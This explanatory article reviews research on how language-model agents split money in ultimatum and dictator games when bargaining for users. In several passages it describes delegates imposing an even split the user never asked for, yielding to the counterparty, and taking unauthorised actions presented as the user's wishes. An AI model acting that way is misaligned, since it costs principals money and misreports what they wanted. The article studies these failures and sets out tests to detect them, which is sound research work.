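# When AI agents split the difference: fairness norms of language models that bargain for other people

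## Delegates, bargaining games and what people do in them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to act for someone as well as write text. Agents now dispute bills, ask businesses for prices and make purchases, and some of these actions determine how money is divided between the user and somebody else. Economists have studied for decades how people divide money, often using two experiments, the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Researchers now run the same experiments on language models.

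Suppose a user tells an agent to divide $100 with a stranger. The agent offers $50, the stranger accepts, and the user keeps the other $50. It isn't obvious whose choice the even split was. The user may have wanted it and not bothered to say so. Or the user may have wanted as much as possible, and the agent offered half because the stranger would probably have turned down less. Or the model may produce even splits whenever a request involves sharing money, whatever the user wants. In that case, a user who would have offered $30, to a stranger who would have taken it, has lost $20. The economists Araujo and Uhlig (2026) put a very similar request to six language models in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, with sums from $10 to $10,000.

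The user in this example is the principal, the person or firm for whom an agent acts. The delegate is the language-model agent that decides or bargains on the principal's behalf. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of the split or deal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the principal briefs the agent, often with private facts and limits, and the counterparty talks to the agent in a separate channel without seeing the briefing. An ordinary chatbot only has to help the person it is talking to, but a delegate has to serve the principal even while it is talking to the counterparty.

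The two sides divide the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal. In a sale, this is the buyer's highest acceptable price minus the seller's lowest. If the owner of a used car will not go below $12,000 and a buyer will pay up to $14,000, the surplus is $2,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and each $100 that the seller's delegate concedes moves $100 from the seller to the buyer. In the $100 example, the surplus is $100 if a refusal would leave both sides with nothing.

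Companies already sell delegates of this kind. Li and Shi list three examples. Pine AI handles phone disputes for its users, including bill negotiation and subscription cancellation. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability, and voice agents in the Qwen app phone restaurants to make bookings. Li works at Pine AI, so this is partly a vendor's account of its own market. Only Pine AI's service plainly bargains over money, which goes further than making calls for a user.

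### The ultimatum game

The instruction to "divide $100 with a stranger" doesn't specify whether the stranger can refuse the split. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a fixed sum. If the other player, the responder, accepts the proposal, both get the proposed amounts. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, and there is no second round.

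If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. The proposer can predict this, so they offer the smallest amount possible. With $100 to split in whole dollars, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $99. Game theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's plan is the best one available at every point in the game and neither player relies on a threat they would not carry out.

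People play differently in experiments. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. The most common offer is exactly half. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gathered 875 offers from earlier studies. Of these, 71 per cent gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, fewer than 4 per cent gave less than a fifth, and almost nobody offered more than half. Responders were more likely to reject lower offers.

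Oosterbeek and colleagues found smaller offers, as a share of the total, and fewer rejections when there was more money to divide, but the effect was too small to support the prediction that proposers will offer next to nothing and responders will take it. In one Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, the stake was worth about three months of a participant's income, and 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake, compared with 66 per cent when the stake was a fifth as large. Offers also vary by culture and are lower in some small-scale societies than in industrialised countries, though researchers have found no society where people behave as predicted.

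### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split the money, and the other cannot refuse. Since nobody can punish a mean split, a self-interested dictator would give nothing.

Actual gifts average roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined more than a hundred of these experiments and found that about 64 per cent of dictators gave something. The amounts vary widely. In one well-known study from 1994, about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, a fifth gave half, and the rest fell in between. In another study from the 1990s, about 40 per cent gave nothing and 40 per cent gave half.

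These numbers are also more fragile than those from the ultimatum game. Giving falls by about half when even the experimenters cannot tell who gave what, which suggests that some dictators give to look decent. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found it robust with one important exception: people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player.

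People offer around 40 per cent to someone who can refuse and 20 to 30 per cent to someone who can't. Part of the ultimatum offer seems meant to avoid a refusal, but that can't explain all of it, because people also give money away in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. If the agent with the $100 offers $50, it offers what a great many people would have offered themselves if the stranger could refuse, but about twice what the average person gives when the stranger can't.

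### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple way to write down a taste for fairness. They suppose that some people count unequal payoffs as a cost, whoever is ahead. This is inequality aversion (they call it "inequity aversion"). For two players, the satisfaction, or utility, of player i is:

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other player's. The term max(x_j − x_i, 0) is how far the player is behind, and it is zero if the player is level or ahead. The player loses α units of utility for each dollar behind. Similarly, max(x_i − x_j, 0) is how far the player is ahead, and the player loses β units of utility for each dollar ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. A player with α = 0.5 who gets $30 while the other player gets $70 is $40 behind, so their utility is 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If α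 and β are both zero, the player cares only about their own money.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead, which seems implausible. A person with a negative β would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but leave them out because they hardly change the results. They set no upper limit on α, so it could be 4, in which case a person who is behind would pay $1 to make the other player lose $1.25.

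Now take a dictator with $100 who gives away an amount g, up to half. The dictator keeps 100 − g and is ahead by 100 − 2g, so:

U = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap by two, because the dictator loses a dollar and the other player gains one. Giving therefore raises the dictator's utility when 2β is greater than 1, or β is above 0.5. Such a dictator gives until the split is even and then stops, since giving another dollar would cost money and also leave the dictator with less than the other player.

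| Dictator's gift | Utility if β = 0.2 | Utility if β = 0.5 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| $25 | 65 | 50 | 45 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The table also puts a size on the problem with delegates. If a principal with β = 0.2 hands the decision to a delegate that gives half, the principal ends up with a utility of 50 when 80 was available. The principal does care a little about the stranger, and the formula already allows for that. The delegate has simply acted as though β were above 0.5. (A language model has no money of its own at stake, so an α or β for a delegate is a description of its choices. It does not show that the model dislikes anything.)

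The formula also explains rejections in the ultimatum game. A responder who refuses gets nothing, but so does the proposer, and the gap between them disappears. If the offer is a share s below one half, accepting it is worth s − α(1 − 2s), which is better than zero only if s is above α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.75 that threshold is 0.3, so the responder turns down anything under $30 out of $100. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer $30, so an observer can learn very little about a proposer's values from a generous ultimatum offer alone.

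Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits behavior in the ultimatum game well but, as they acknowledge, fits the dictator game poorly. It predicts that a dictator gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if it is above, yet many dictators give something in between. They suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow more than in proportion to the lead. A dictator would then give away the first few dollars, which relieve the most discomfort, and keep the rest. The formula also leaves out intentions. If a responder rejects $10 because the offer seems insulting, this can be represented only as a larger α.

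The 40 to 50 per cent figure applies less well to ordinary commerce, where people often compete for a deal. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment, run in four countries, in which nine proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically the whole surplus. In a smaller study, several responders competed for one proposer's offer, and the average offer fell to 15 per cent by the fifth round. Fehr and Schmidt explain these results without assuming that people care less about fairness in a market. A lone responder can force equality by refusing, but one competitor among many can't, because somebody else will take the deal. A delegate buying a common product from one of twenty sellers is therefore in a different position from one bargaining with a single landlord, and people behave differently in those two positions.

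### Preference training and the first experiments on models

A language model might pick up a habit of even splits from both the text it first learns from and its later preference training. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, much of which treats half each as the fair answer. Developers then use preference training to adjust the model towards answers that people or graders rate highly. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. Raters generally see the text of an answer but not how much money a principal would have after the negotiation, so a considerate-sounding proposal may score well even if it would cost the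 principal a lot.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that preference training over-corrects some models towards politeness, and Li and Shi blame it for agents that give way to whoever is speaking to them. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither paper tests them by comparing the same model before and after preference training. The effect also cannot be a uniform push towards generosity. Anthropic and OpenAI both use preference training, but Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports that Anthropic's models offer 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games while OpenAI's newest models offer less.

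The earliest experiments, from 2022 to 2024, mostly tested whether models resemble people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models from OpenAI's GPT series predict whether a named person, such as "Ms. Huang", would accept a given share of $10. The largest model they tested on this task closely tracked human acceptance rates, while smaller ones accepted fair and unfair offers about equally often. The match may partly be recall, since the training text almost certainly included descriptions of the ultimatum game. The models were also forecasting a responder's decision rather than choosing an offer for a user. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wrote short stories with the structure of these games and found that larger GPT-3 models with extra training to follow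 instructions tended to pick options that looked cooperative. However, the proposer in their version of the ultimatum game kept the money even after a refusal, which removes the usual reason to offer more. Araujo and Uhlig also cite a 2023 paper in which Guo argued that ChatGPT plays largely as humans do across several games, and 2024 work by Mei and colleagues on the preferences implied by models' choices in games that include the dictator game.

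## How to tell an imposed norm from good bargaining

Comparing a model's offers with people's offers shows whether the two look alike. It doesn't show whether the principal got what they wanted.

### Four explanations for an even split

The delegate may offer $50 because the responder would probably refuse less. This is strategic fairness, and it serves a principal who cares only about money. In represented fairness, the delegate makes a fair offer because the principal wants to be fair. In imposed fairness, the delegate makes a generous offer that serves neither the principal's payoff nor the principal's values. The remaining explanation is incompetence, where the delegate aims for the best result for the principal but miscalculates, misjudges the responder, or works out one offer and then makes another.

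These explanations make different predictions. If the agent is bargaining strategically, its offer falls once the responder can no longer refuse. If it is representing its principal's values, its offer stays the same in that case but changes when those values change. If it is imposing a fairness norm, its offer stays near half in both cases. If it is incompetent, its offer may be too high or too low, and improves when somebody supplies the missing fact or does the arithmetic.

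In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of incompetence that would look like greed to anyone who saw only the offer. They told a small Llama model that it was selfless and that its goal was to maximise its share of $10. The model reasoned its way to $5 each, then proposed $8 for itself and $2 for the other player.

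*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes the same difficulty for cooperation in general. An agent may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has a wrong picture of the opponent. It may also seem selfish because it fails to plan ahead. An observer who assumes that the agent always picks the best action for its goals will mistake its errors for values.

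### What an even offer costs

Suppose a responder accepts 50% of offers of $20 out of $100, 75% of offers of $30, 95% of offers of $40, and all offers of $50. These rates are invented, but people do refuse lower offers more often. The expected payoff is the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The last two columns use Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which subtracts β for each dollar the proposer gets above the responder's share, and count a refusal as zero.

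| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff in dollars | Expected utility if β = 0.2 | Expected utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 40 | 34 | 22 |
| $30 | 75% | 52.5 | 46.5 | 34.5 |
| $40 | 95% | 57 | 53.2 | 45.6 |
| $50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With the veto, a principal who cares only about money does best by offering $40, so an even split costs them $7 on average, compared with $50 in the dictator game. A principal with β = 0.2 loses about 3 from an even split with the veto and 30 in the dictator game. A principal with β = 0.6 loses nothing from an even split in either game.

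When the responder can veto the offer, offering half costs so little that a slightly pessimistic forecast can make it the best choice. If the delegate expects the responder to accept $30 only 70 per cent of the time and $40 only 80 per cent of the time, those offers are worth $49 and $48, and $50 becomes the best choice. A delegate trying to make as much money as possible can therefore offer half. If the chances in the table are the true ones, its forecasting error costs $7. A norm of equality would produce the same offer, so the experimenter also needs to know what the delegate expected the responder to do.

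### Tests that separate the explanations

One test is to remove the other side's power to refuse, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) does by having models play the dictator game, where the recipient must accept whatever the model gives. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human subjects in both this game and the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave away more than people did in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than people did as a proposer in the ultimatum game. The risk of refusal can't explain the extra generosity of GPT and DeepSeek, because it appeared only when the recipient couldn't refuse.

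That result still doesn't establish imposed fairness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and self-image as possible motives for giving when the recipient has no veto, and the dictator game alone can't distinguish between them. Also, in most of these experiments the prompt describes the money as the model's own, so the model has no principal to be disloyal to. Its fairness can only be called imposed if the experimenter adds a user with known wishes.

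Leaving the responder's veto in place can also distort estimates of inequality aversion. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had models play proposer and responder in 56 versions of the ultimatum game, sampling each version 100 times. It then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, which it calls envy and guilt, to their play. The estimates showed more guilt and less envy in the models than in humans. But a proposer that offers $40 because the responder might reject $30 can appear to show guilt even if its motive is money.

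When a delegate is the responder in a single-round game, turning down $10 costs its principal $10 and gains nothing in return. If the principal has said that only money matters, the refusal reflects either a norm or a mistake. Acceptance is harder to interpret. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates β at about 0.54 for Google's Gemma, which is just high enough to favour an even split in the dictator game, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer as a responder. The paper interprets this as a form of fairness tilted towards the other player. But a player that cared only about money and worried that low offers would be refused would behave the same way, offering enough to avoid a refusal and accepting any positive offer. Running Gemma as a dictator would help to decide between the two readings, because the other player can't refuse in that game and a player that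 cared only about money would give nothing.

In the comparison with human subjects, every model except DeepSeek was willing to accept less than people were. The GPT model also gave more than people did when it played the dictator. This looks closer to giving way to the other side than to a firm attachment to equality, which would have led it to insist on equal splits in both roles.

The game should also be one-shot and anonymous, since a principal who will meet the counterparty again, or whose name is on the offer, has ordinary commercial reasons to be generous. Repeated offers within a single game create a similar problem. Yadav and colleagues gave two agents up to five rounds to divide $10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. When Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to be greedy and paired with a fair or greedy responder, the two agents ended up splitting the money evenly. Yadav and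 colleagues describe this as a breakdown of the assigned character.

Their own figures fit strategic concession at least as well. Claude's opening proposals kept at least 70 per cent, and the games lasted between 4.9 and 5 rounds on average. It came down to half at about the last moment, when another refusal would have left it with nothing. Against a selfless responder it kept 89 to 90 per cent, and the responder accepted in the first round. A delegate with a fixed norm of equality would hardly have asked for $9 there. (There were only ten games in each condition, so the numbers are rough.)

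The same caution applies to their main experiment with older models, where greedy proposers settled for 60 to 64 per cent of the money, although the researchers expected at least 70. They suspect that preference training restrains the models. That may be right, but a settlement depends on both players, and the greedy agents described their own opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games.

A more direct test is to state the principal's goal: "I want to keep as much as I can, and I don't mind what the other person gets." If the delegate then keeps all $100 in the dictator game, its earlier even split was a guess about the user. If it still gives half, represented fairness can't explain the split. This test only works if the instructions don't contradict each other. Yadav and colleagues told every proposer to maximise its share and to stay very consistent with its assigned character, which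 was sometimes selfless. No offer from a selfless character can satisfy both demands, so failing to follow one of them isn't good evidence of a norm.

Varying the user's values checks the opposite case, in which the user wants to be generous. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two prompts for a $100 dictator game that are identical except that one calls the model "generous" and the other "selfish". These prompts can be adapted for a delegate by making the changed word describe the user instead. A faithful delegate gives more for the generous user, while a delegate with an imposed norm gives about the same for both.

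The experimenter should also include some less familiar wishes. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), three models always chose correctly when the prompt assigned them a preference for equality or self-interest, but they did poorly with two less common preferences. Those models are now old, but the result still shows how a lack of skill can look like an imposed norm. A model that can't carry out an unusual wish may fall back on an equal split because it is the most familiar one.

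A test for an imposed norm should vary both the prompt's wording and the stakes. *Benevolent Dictators?* reports that slight changes to a prompt can shift models' decisions significantly. *Sparks of Rationality* uses several equivalent phrasings and every whole-dollar stake from $5 to $15. Varying the stakes can reveal that a model always gives $5, which looks fair when the stake is $10 but is only a third of $15.

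An experimenter can test the delegate's competence directly by stating in the prompt how likely each offer is to be accepted and asking for each offer's expected payoff. Suppose the user wants only money, and the delegate correctly calculates that offering $40 has an expected payoff of $57, while offering $50 has an expected payoff of $50. If it still offers $50, errors in arithmetic or forecasting don't explain the choice.

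Models' own explanations are a weaker guide. Araujo and Uhlig collected a reason with each offer and found that models mostly invoked fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. Some called the ultimatum game zero-sum, which is wrong because a refusal destroys the money. Others appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although the game had only one round. Mistral's model advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to another AI, to maximise the chance of getting something. Taken at face value, that reason makes the advice bad strategy rather than kindness. Araujo and Uhlig also count as an error the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing theirs alone. That claim can be defended, because any split qualifies if the responder's strategy is to refuse everything lower, although only the near-zero offer is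 subgame-perfect. They rightly warn that a model's stated reason doesn't prove how it produced the number.

Results from these simple games may not carry over to richer ones. Abels and colleagues gave models 15 standard tests of preferences and also had them play three games about shared resources and public goods. The preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, while a statistical model fitted to one game retained some predictive value in the others. That model estimates how much weight an agent puts on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, together with the errors it makes, such as planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action or choosing at random. Abels and colleagues treat these errors as a rival explanation for choices that would otherwise seem to reflect the agent's values. Delegates should therefore be given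 the tests above on their actual task, because a model that keeps everything in a dictator game may still give money away when it negotiates a rent.

### The forgone-payoff measure

Araujo and Uhlig offer a single number for what a proposer gives up. The forgone payoff is the share of the best obtainable payoff that the delegate's choice gives up. In slightly simplified notation:

forgone share = (M − π) / M, where M = U − T

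U is the sum to divide and T is the smallest amount that the responder is assumed to accept, so M is the most the proposer could keep. The actual payoff π is what the proposer keeps if the offer is at least T, and zero otherwise. For human responders, the paper sets T at 25 per cent of the total, which it calls a reasonable threshold but does not derive from data. For AI responders, T is the model's own average minimum for the same stake and the same types of player.

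With $100 to divide and a human responder, the proposer's best payoff is $75. A proposer who offers $25 forgoes none of it, and one who splits the money evenly forgoes $25 of the $75, or 33 per cent. One who offers $24 forgoes 100 per cent, because the formula assumes that the responder will refuse. One who gives away the whole $100 also forgoes 100 per cent, so a very stingy proposer and a very generous one get the same score.

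The sharp threshold also gives the wrong value for the offers in between. The next table compares it with the acceptance chances from the earlier example, where the best expected payoff was $57.

| Offer | Forgone share with a 25% threshold | Forgone share with the example's chances |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100% | 30% |
| $30 | 7% | 8% |
| $40 | 20% | 0% |
| $50 | 33% | 12% |

If real responders are at all like those in the example, the threshold makes an even split look almost three times as costly as it is and penalises the $40 offer that a principal who cares mainly about money should want.

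Because of this flaw, a high forgone share in the paper's results can reflect very low offers rather than generous ones. When GPT-5 mini advises a human who faces another human, Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates imply average offers of about 1.5 per cent at a stake of $10 and 6 per cent at $10,000. Its forgone share still averages about 92 per cent, because the formula treats almost all of these offers as refused. (A few must have reached 25 per cent, or the score would be 100.) Gemma offers between roughly zero and 7 per cent in the same situation and scores 100 per cent. A DeepSeek model, the most generous of the three, offers 46 to 49 per cent and has the lowest score, 31 per cent.

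GPT-5 mini scores even higher, at 96 per cent, when it advises a human who faces an AI. The assumed threshold in that case is below 1 per cent of the total, so most of the offers must have missed it by a fraction of a percentage point, but they are still scored as a total loss.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models put acceptance ahead of payoff. That is a reasonable account of the DeepSeek model, but it can't explain offers of 2 per cent to a human, because a delegate that wanted acceptance above all would offer much more. GPT-5 mini may be applying the textbook solution for players who care only about money. It gave this reasoning in one recorded explanation for offering 1 per cent. Against real people, this is probably incompetence, a wrong forecast that costs the user money without benefiting anybody else.

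The measure would be more useful if researchers estimated acceptance chances from human data and reported its two kinds of loss separately. In the $100 example, the $50 offer loses $7 by conceding more than necessary, and the $20 offer loses $17 because the responder refuses too often. Only the loss from conceding too much could be evidence of imposed fairness.

### When the user has not said what they want

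In Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, the user also never says that they want as much money as possible. They say that they have $10 to split with someone else, explain what happens if that person refuses, and ask how much to offer. A delegate that suggests half may be guessing that an ordinary person would want to be fair, and for many people that guess would be right.

Delegates often have to guess in this way because, as *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out, a model has to infer a user's true preferences from prompts, earlier context, past behaviour and any demographic details it has. Human norms give it some guidance. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people consider low dictator offers less acceptable when a model makes them on someone's behalf. It also cites earlier evidence that people disapprove of giving away more than half, which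 they see as unfair to the proposer. A guess of half is therefore defensible, much more so than a guess of 70 per cent.

An agent doesn't always have to guess the preferences that a user's request leaves open. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent act if one action is acceptable under every preference the request allows. If each preference could be satisfied but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask the user. If nothing can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

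To apply this to the $100 example, suppose the user either cares only about money or has β = 0.6, and would accept any result within 5 units of their best. With the veto in place, an offer of $40 is ideal for the money-minded user and about 4 units short of the best result for the user with β = 0.6, so the delegate can make it without asking. In the dictator game, the money-minded user would give at most $5, while the user with β = 0.6 would give at least $25. No gift suits both, so the delegate should ask.

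*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle the action from cases where they don't. It warns that an agent built on such a model may do something the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted. A delegate's claim that it split the money evenly on the user's behalf is therefore weak evidence that the user wanted an even split. If the same delegate keeps the money for the user once asked to get as much as possible, the even split was a default that an instruction could change, and the user lost money because nobody asked what they wanted.

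## What models offer for themselves and for a user

Many users will never tell an agent to get as much money as possible. Araujo and Uhlig tested what models suggest without that instruction, and whether they treat a user's money differently from their own. Most ultimatum experiments on models leave out the second test.

### Six models and four prompts

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

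In two of the four prompts, the model has the money and proposes how much to give the other player. In the other two, a user has the money and asks the model how much to propose. In each pair, the other player is a person in one prompt and another AI model in the other. Araujo and Uhlig ran all four prompts with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, which makes 16 settings per model. They say they repeated each setting 50 times, always in a new conversation, but the answers they report average 75 to 100 per setting for every model except GPT-5 mini. Each answer had to give a reason, the amount to keep and the amount to hand over, and they discarded answers in which the two amounts didn't add up to the total.

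The next table shows each model's average offer as a percentage of the total. The three columns of changes are in percentage points and come from a single regression, so each holds the other two factors constant. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero. The last column comes from separate prompts in which the model was the responder.

| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a user | Change when the responder is human | Change when the stake is ten times larger | Lowest share it would accept |
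|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | −10.2 | +6.8 | +0.1* | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −1.1* | −23.6 | +5.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1 | −12.8 | +27.2 | −4.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −71.6 | −1.8* | −6.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +0.9* | +6.6 | −5.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −5.3 | +12.9 | −15.6 | 36.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B offered more than 80 per cent when it played for itself and only about 10 per cent when it advised a user. Its average is close to the 40 per cent that people offer only because these high and low offers offset each other.

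### The user's money and the model's own

Four of the six models offered less when they advised a user than when they bargained for themselves, and the drop was very large for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma and Mistral showed no significant change on average. These averages combine human and AI responders. When the responder was a person, the estimates show all six models suggesting less for a user than they offered for themselves, by 3 points for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral, 14 for GPT-5 mini, 17 for Gemma, 20 for the small Llama and 55 for the large one. When the responder was another AI, Gemma, Mistral and the small Llama suggested more for a user, by 9 to 15 points. Gemma's overall change was about zero because its increase with AI responders offset its decrease with people.

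The size of the stake matters too. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression fits a separate line through the four stakes for each prompt, which gives these approximate offers to a human responder, again as percentages of the total:

| Model | For itself, $10 | For a user, $10 | For itself, $10,000 | For a user, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 2 | 19 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 0 | 29 | 7 |
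| DeepSeek 32B | 50 | 49 | 50 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 1 | 32 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 70 | 57 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81 | 85 | 84 | 40 |

(A straight line is a crude summary of four points. For Llama 3.3 70B at $10 it gives an impossible 113 per cent, entered here as 100, and for Gemma advising a user at $10 it gives slightly less than zero.)

With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B gave a person almost all of it when the money was its own, but advised a user to give almost nothing. With $10,000, the two offers were about the same. The average drop of 72 points therefore combines gaps of nearly the whole sum with gaps close to zero.

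A user who lets one of these models bargain for them could lose money by offering too much or by offering so little that the other side refuses. Mistral suggests that a user with $10 give away about $7, which is more than is needed to avoid a refusal, since people who reject offers reject those that leave them with less than half. GPT-5 mini and Gemma suggest so little that most people would probably refuse. DeepSeek's advice is close to what people most often do, but it told users facing another AI to offer only about 10 per cent at every stake, so its advice doesn't reflect a fixed preference for equal shares.

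When the large Llama played for itself, it was even more generous to other AIs than to people, offering them nearly everything. One explanation for its drop is that a language model has no use for $10 but a user does, so giving the money away is sensible only when the model plays for itself. That wouldn't explain why it offered more to other AIs, which have no more use for the money than it does.

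The wording could also explain part of the drop. The two advising prompts open with a request for help with "an economic problem", while the prompts in which the model owns the money open with the amount it has. The word "economic" may lead a model trained on textbooks to give the textbook answer, which is to offer as little as possible. Araujo and Uhlig didn't test the advising prompts without that phrase, so their comparison can't separate loyalty to a user from recognition of a textbook problem.

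### Stakes, refusals and reasons

Four of the six models offered a smaller share when there was more money to divide. People do this too, but only slightly. The small Llama's offers fell much more, from about 83 per cent of $10 to 44 per cent of $10,000 across all the prompts. When Gemma advised users, it suggested offering a larger share as the total grew. When the responder was an AI, its suggested offer rose from almost nothing at $10 to more than four-fifths of the total at $10,000, so a user who first tried it with $10 would not have expected the larger offer.

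Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the lowest share a responder should accept. GPT-5 mini would take almost anything. Mistral's answers averaged 47 per cent and were no lower when the sum was large, so a user who followed its advice on $10,000 would turn down $4,000. The small Llama would accept a low offer from another AI when it played for itself, but it insisted on at least half whenever a person was on either side. The other five models set slightly or moderately lower thresholds for a user than for themselves, which helps a user who wants only money.

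These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the same models' offers. On average, Llama 3.3 70B would accept about a tenth of the total, yet it offered other AIs nearly everything. If it expected them to decide as it does, it could have offered them a small share and kept the rest. Mistral offered 62 per cent and demanded at least 47. A firm norm of equal shares can't explain an offer above half.

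Models mostly justified their offers as a way to avoid refusal, and when an answer stated that the responder's needs or threshold were unknown, it usually treated a generous offer as the safe choice. Models kept citing fairness even as they moved away from equal splits for a different stake or opponent, so it is doubtful that fairness determined the amount. DeepSeek justified one even split by saying that it would "maximize the total utility for both parties". This is wrong in money terms, because any accepted split of $10 hands out $10. It is also a strange aim for a delegate, since it counts the responder's gain as equal to the user's. Other answers gave the textbook argument for the smallest possible offer, then added that real people might refuse it as unfair.

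All these results come from a narrow range of models and prompts. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of the six models on an ordinary notebook computer and capped most answers at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which leaves little room for reasoning. They also used only one wording per setting. The standard errors are small because a model tends to answer the same prompt in the same way, so they are little help in predicting how it would answer a paraphrase.

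### Larger models and other developers

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. The gap in ultimatum offers between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newest ones also appears in the Nash demand game, where both players simultaneously name the share they want and get nothing if their demands exceed the total. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent, less than an even split, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more.

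Most of Affonso's evidence concerns cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Defecting scores more in a single round whatever the other player does. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent for people in one-shot versions of the game.

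The last of the models' ten rounds is a little like a dictator game because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a strategic player would. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, compared with a typical 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

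Affonso's results don't support assuming that a cooperative delegate will also give away a firm's money. When models bargained with one another, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, regardless of how often they cooperated in other games. Llama 3.3 70B, which offered other AIs nearly everything in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected. Models don't seem to have a single trait of generosity that shows up in every game.

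A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the old one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several releases. OpenAI's decline was mainly in its small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. A company that tests its delegate and later upgrades the model would have to test it again.

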